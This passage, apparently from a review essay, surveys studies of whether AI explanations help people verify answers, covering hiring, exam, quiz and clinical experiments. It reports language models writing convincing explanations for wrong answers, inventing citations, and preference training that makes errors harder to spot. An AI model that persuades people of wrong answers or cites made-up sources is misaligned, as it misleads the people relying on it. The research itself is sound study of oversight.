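Two of their examples show that the form of the explanation matters less than the question. In both, the explanation highlights part of a text. If the question is where Einstein was born, and the highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia says Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the question is whether a film review is positive, a highlighted phrase about wonderful special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

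An explanation sometimes lets people check only part of an answer. If an AI's answer is that one exit is the nearest of three, drawing the path to it shows that the exit can be reached but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest paths to all three. The ibuprofen warning is similarly incomplete if the software shows why ibuprofen is risky but leaves out the risks of the alternative painkiller.

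An explanation that exposes bad reasoning may not help much, because the answer could still be right, and a reader who rejects the reasoning has to work out the answer from scratch. Some questions, such as whether a released prisoner will offend again, have no answer that anyone can check in advance. For these, a careful person has little choice but to consider how often the system has been right before.

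Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is verifiable matters more than whether it is faithful. The factors of 2^67 − 1 support this, because anyone can check them by multiplying, without knowing how they were found. But Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, and may be useful to developers looking for faults.

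### Explanations that language models write

Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, so readers have a hard time judging an answer by its explanation. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied readers who know something that the model doesn't. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company would hire, using ten of its past decisions as a guide. For each candidate, they made their own decision, saw advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct final decision.

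In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them plainly that the AI didn't have it. One group saw only the AI's advice, and two others also saw shorter or longer versions of its reasoning:

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
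|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, next 20 rounds | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone did better with the extra rating, but people who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often and gained less. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. The last row may overstate this effect, because seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, which left them less to gain. But there was no good reason to trust the advice more after reading an argument that ignored the most important rating. A doctor is in the same position if her patient has just told her that he stopped taking his diuretic and the software then gives a long explanation of why his diuretic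 is dangerous.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested explanations designed to mislead. Each of the 205 participants read 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A language model had written a case for each wrong answer, in a variety of styles, and the researchers had removed the least convincing explanations.

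After each rating, participants said what they had based it on. About two-thirds of the time, they chose the explanation. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, so the explanations had barely helped them tell the difference. When people said they had used their own knowledge, their trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. They told right answers from wrong ones much better, but they still trusted the wrong ones about as much as everyone else did.

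These figures are reliable only if people know why they trusted an answer, and the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs give reason to doubt that they do. People may also say they used their own knowledge mainly when an answer matches what they already believe. The study measured trust ratings, not decisions, so it can't show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers.

The most persuasive misleading explanations tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone. People trusted wrong answers about one point more on hard questions than on easy ones, so the explanations were most convincing where readers most needed help.

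In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether explanations help by asking 19 undergraduates to mark answers to competition-style mathematics problems as right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with the model's written justification and eight without it. They were right 80.9% of the time with justifications and 83.6% without. The difference is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, which is far too small to show that justifications do harm, but the results give no sign that they help. The students could already solve many of the problems themselves, so the justifications had less to add.

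Zhu and colleagues also propose a score for **error verifiability**, meaning how well a justification helps a reader judge whether an answer is correct. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the justification. The score is the average of the reader's accuracy in the four groups:

```
                       Answer wrong     Answer right
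Judged correctly
without justification       a                b

Judged incorrectly
without justification       c                d

Score = (a + b + c + d) / 4
```

A reader who accepts every answer gets 0 for both groups of wrong answers and 1 for both groups of right ones, and so scores 0.5. Measured by ordinary accuracy, the same reader would score 90% if 90% of the answers were right.

To apply the score on a larger scale, Zhu and colleagues used other language models as readers. These readers' judgments agreed only moderately with the students', so the results are tentative. More accurate models tended to get lower verifiability scores, mainly because readers were worse at judging their wrong answers. Training one model to produce responses that people prefer lowered readers' accuracy on the hardest group of wrong answers (c) from about 72% to 60%. If this holds for human readers, people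 will find it harder to spot the mistakes that more accurate models still make.

Outside information helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. For math problems, the researchers compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem and used the disagreements to point out possible errors. For factual questions, they added the results of a fact-check. Rewriting the model's justifications in a different style didn't help, and neither did matching their wording to the model's confidence.

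### Evidence, knowledge and displayed confidence

Quiz players have to decide under time pressure whether to trust an answer, and they soon learn whether they were right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced players compete in live tournaments alongside 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

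The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and even someone who always knew which of the two to pick would have scored only 77.6%. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one.

This is one of the best results reported in any study of people and AI, but little of it can be credited to explanations. An observer who coded the teams' discussions found that they usually based their decisions on whether the AI systems agreed (54.8% of decisions) or on what they knew themselves (35.0%). They relied mainly on an explanation in only 4.4% of decisions. The study also had no comparison group that played without explanations.

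Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of the explanations to see which were associated with correct answers and which with the answers teams chose. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted whether the answer was correct with 76% accuracy, and ratings of how coherent its reasoning was did so with 72% accuracy. More superficial features predicted the teams' choices, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70% accuracy) or resembled the question in wording and meaning. Tying the answer to specific evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked high for both correctness and teams' choices. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations did this.

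These are correlations, and easy questions may produce better explanations. But they help explain why misleading citations worked so well on Fan and colleagues' participants. A quiz player can immediately check a quotation against the question, whereas a reader learns nothing from "according to a 2021 study" without finding the study, which a model can easily invent. The ibuprofen software should therefore link "filtration rate 28" to the laboratory report, with its date, and link each claim about risk to the relevant passage of a guideline.

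The reader also has to know enough to recognise a good answer. Fok and Weld take this condition from older research on groups, which found that a member who has solved a problem can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise the solution and there is time to demonstrate it. An explanation of the ibuprofen warning can therefore help a doctor judge whether the warning is right, but only persuade her patient to accept it.

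Showing the AI's confidence is a simpler form of help, and in the review tasks it worked about as well as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues had first **calibrated** the scores for those tasks, adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% were right. Nobody had calibrated the scores across the quiz systems. When teams relied mainly on those scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. An explanation was more useful here, because anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can see that the answer is element 7.

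### Whether professionals behave differently

Most of these participants were doing a short online task for a few dollars. Those judging reviews spent 13 minutes and earned $3.35 on average. A doctor has years of training, colleagues to consult and a patient who could die, so she might check explanations far more carefully. The maze experiments give this objection some support, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when being right paid more. Chen, Gao and Liang acknowledge that professionals could be harder to persuade than their participants because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or easier to persuade because they find reasoning in their field's jargon especially convincing.

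*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Without help, their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a reasonably good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when the clinicians also saw an image marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the images. The difference between those two drops wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that explanations protected clinicians from bad advice. However, the clinicians were judging written cases rather than treating patients, and the images gave them no way to verify the model's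 diagnosis.

Field evidence is scarcer. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians who had an AI assistant made fewer errors, but the trial tested the assistant as a whole and can't show what its explanations contributed. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina followed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. The AI tools' results often conflicted with the radiologists' opinions and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Radiologists in two departments eventually left the AI's results out of their final judgments. Those in the third took time to work out how each result related to their own reading of the scan, and regularly used the results.

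The radiologists who ignored their tools accepted too little advice, unlike most participants in the online experiments, who accepted too much. Gor and colleagues' quiz players also failed to follow good advice more often than they followed bad advice. For experienced people, an explanation they can check may be most valuable when it gives them a reason to change their minds.
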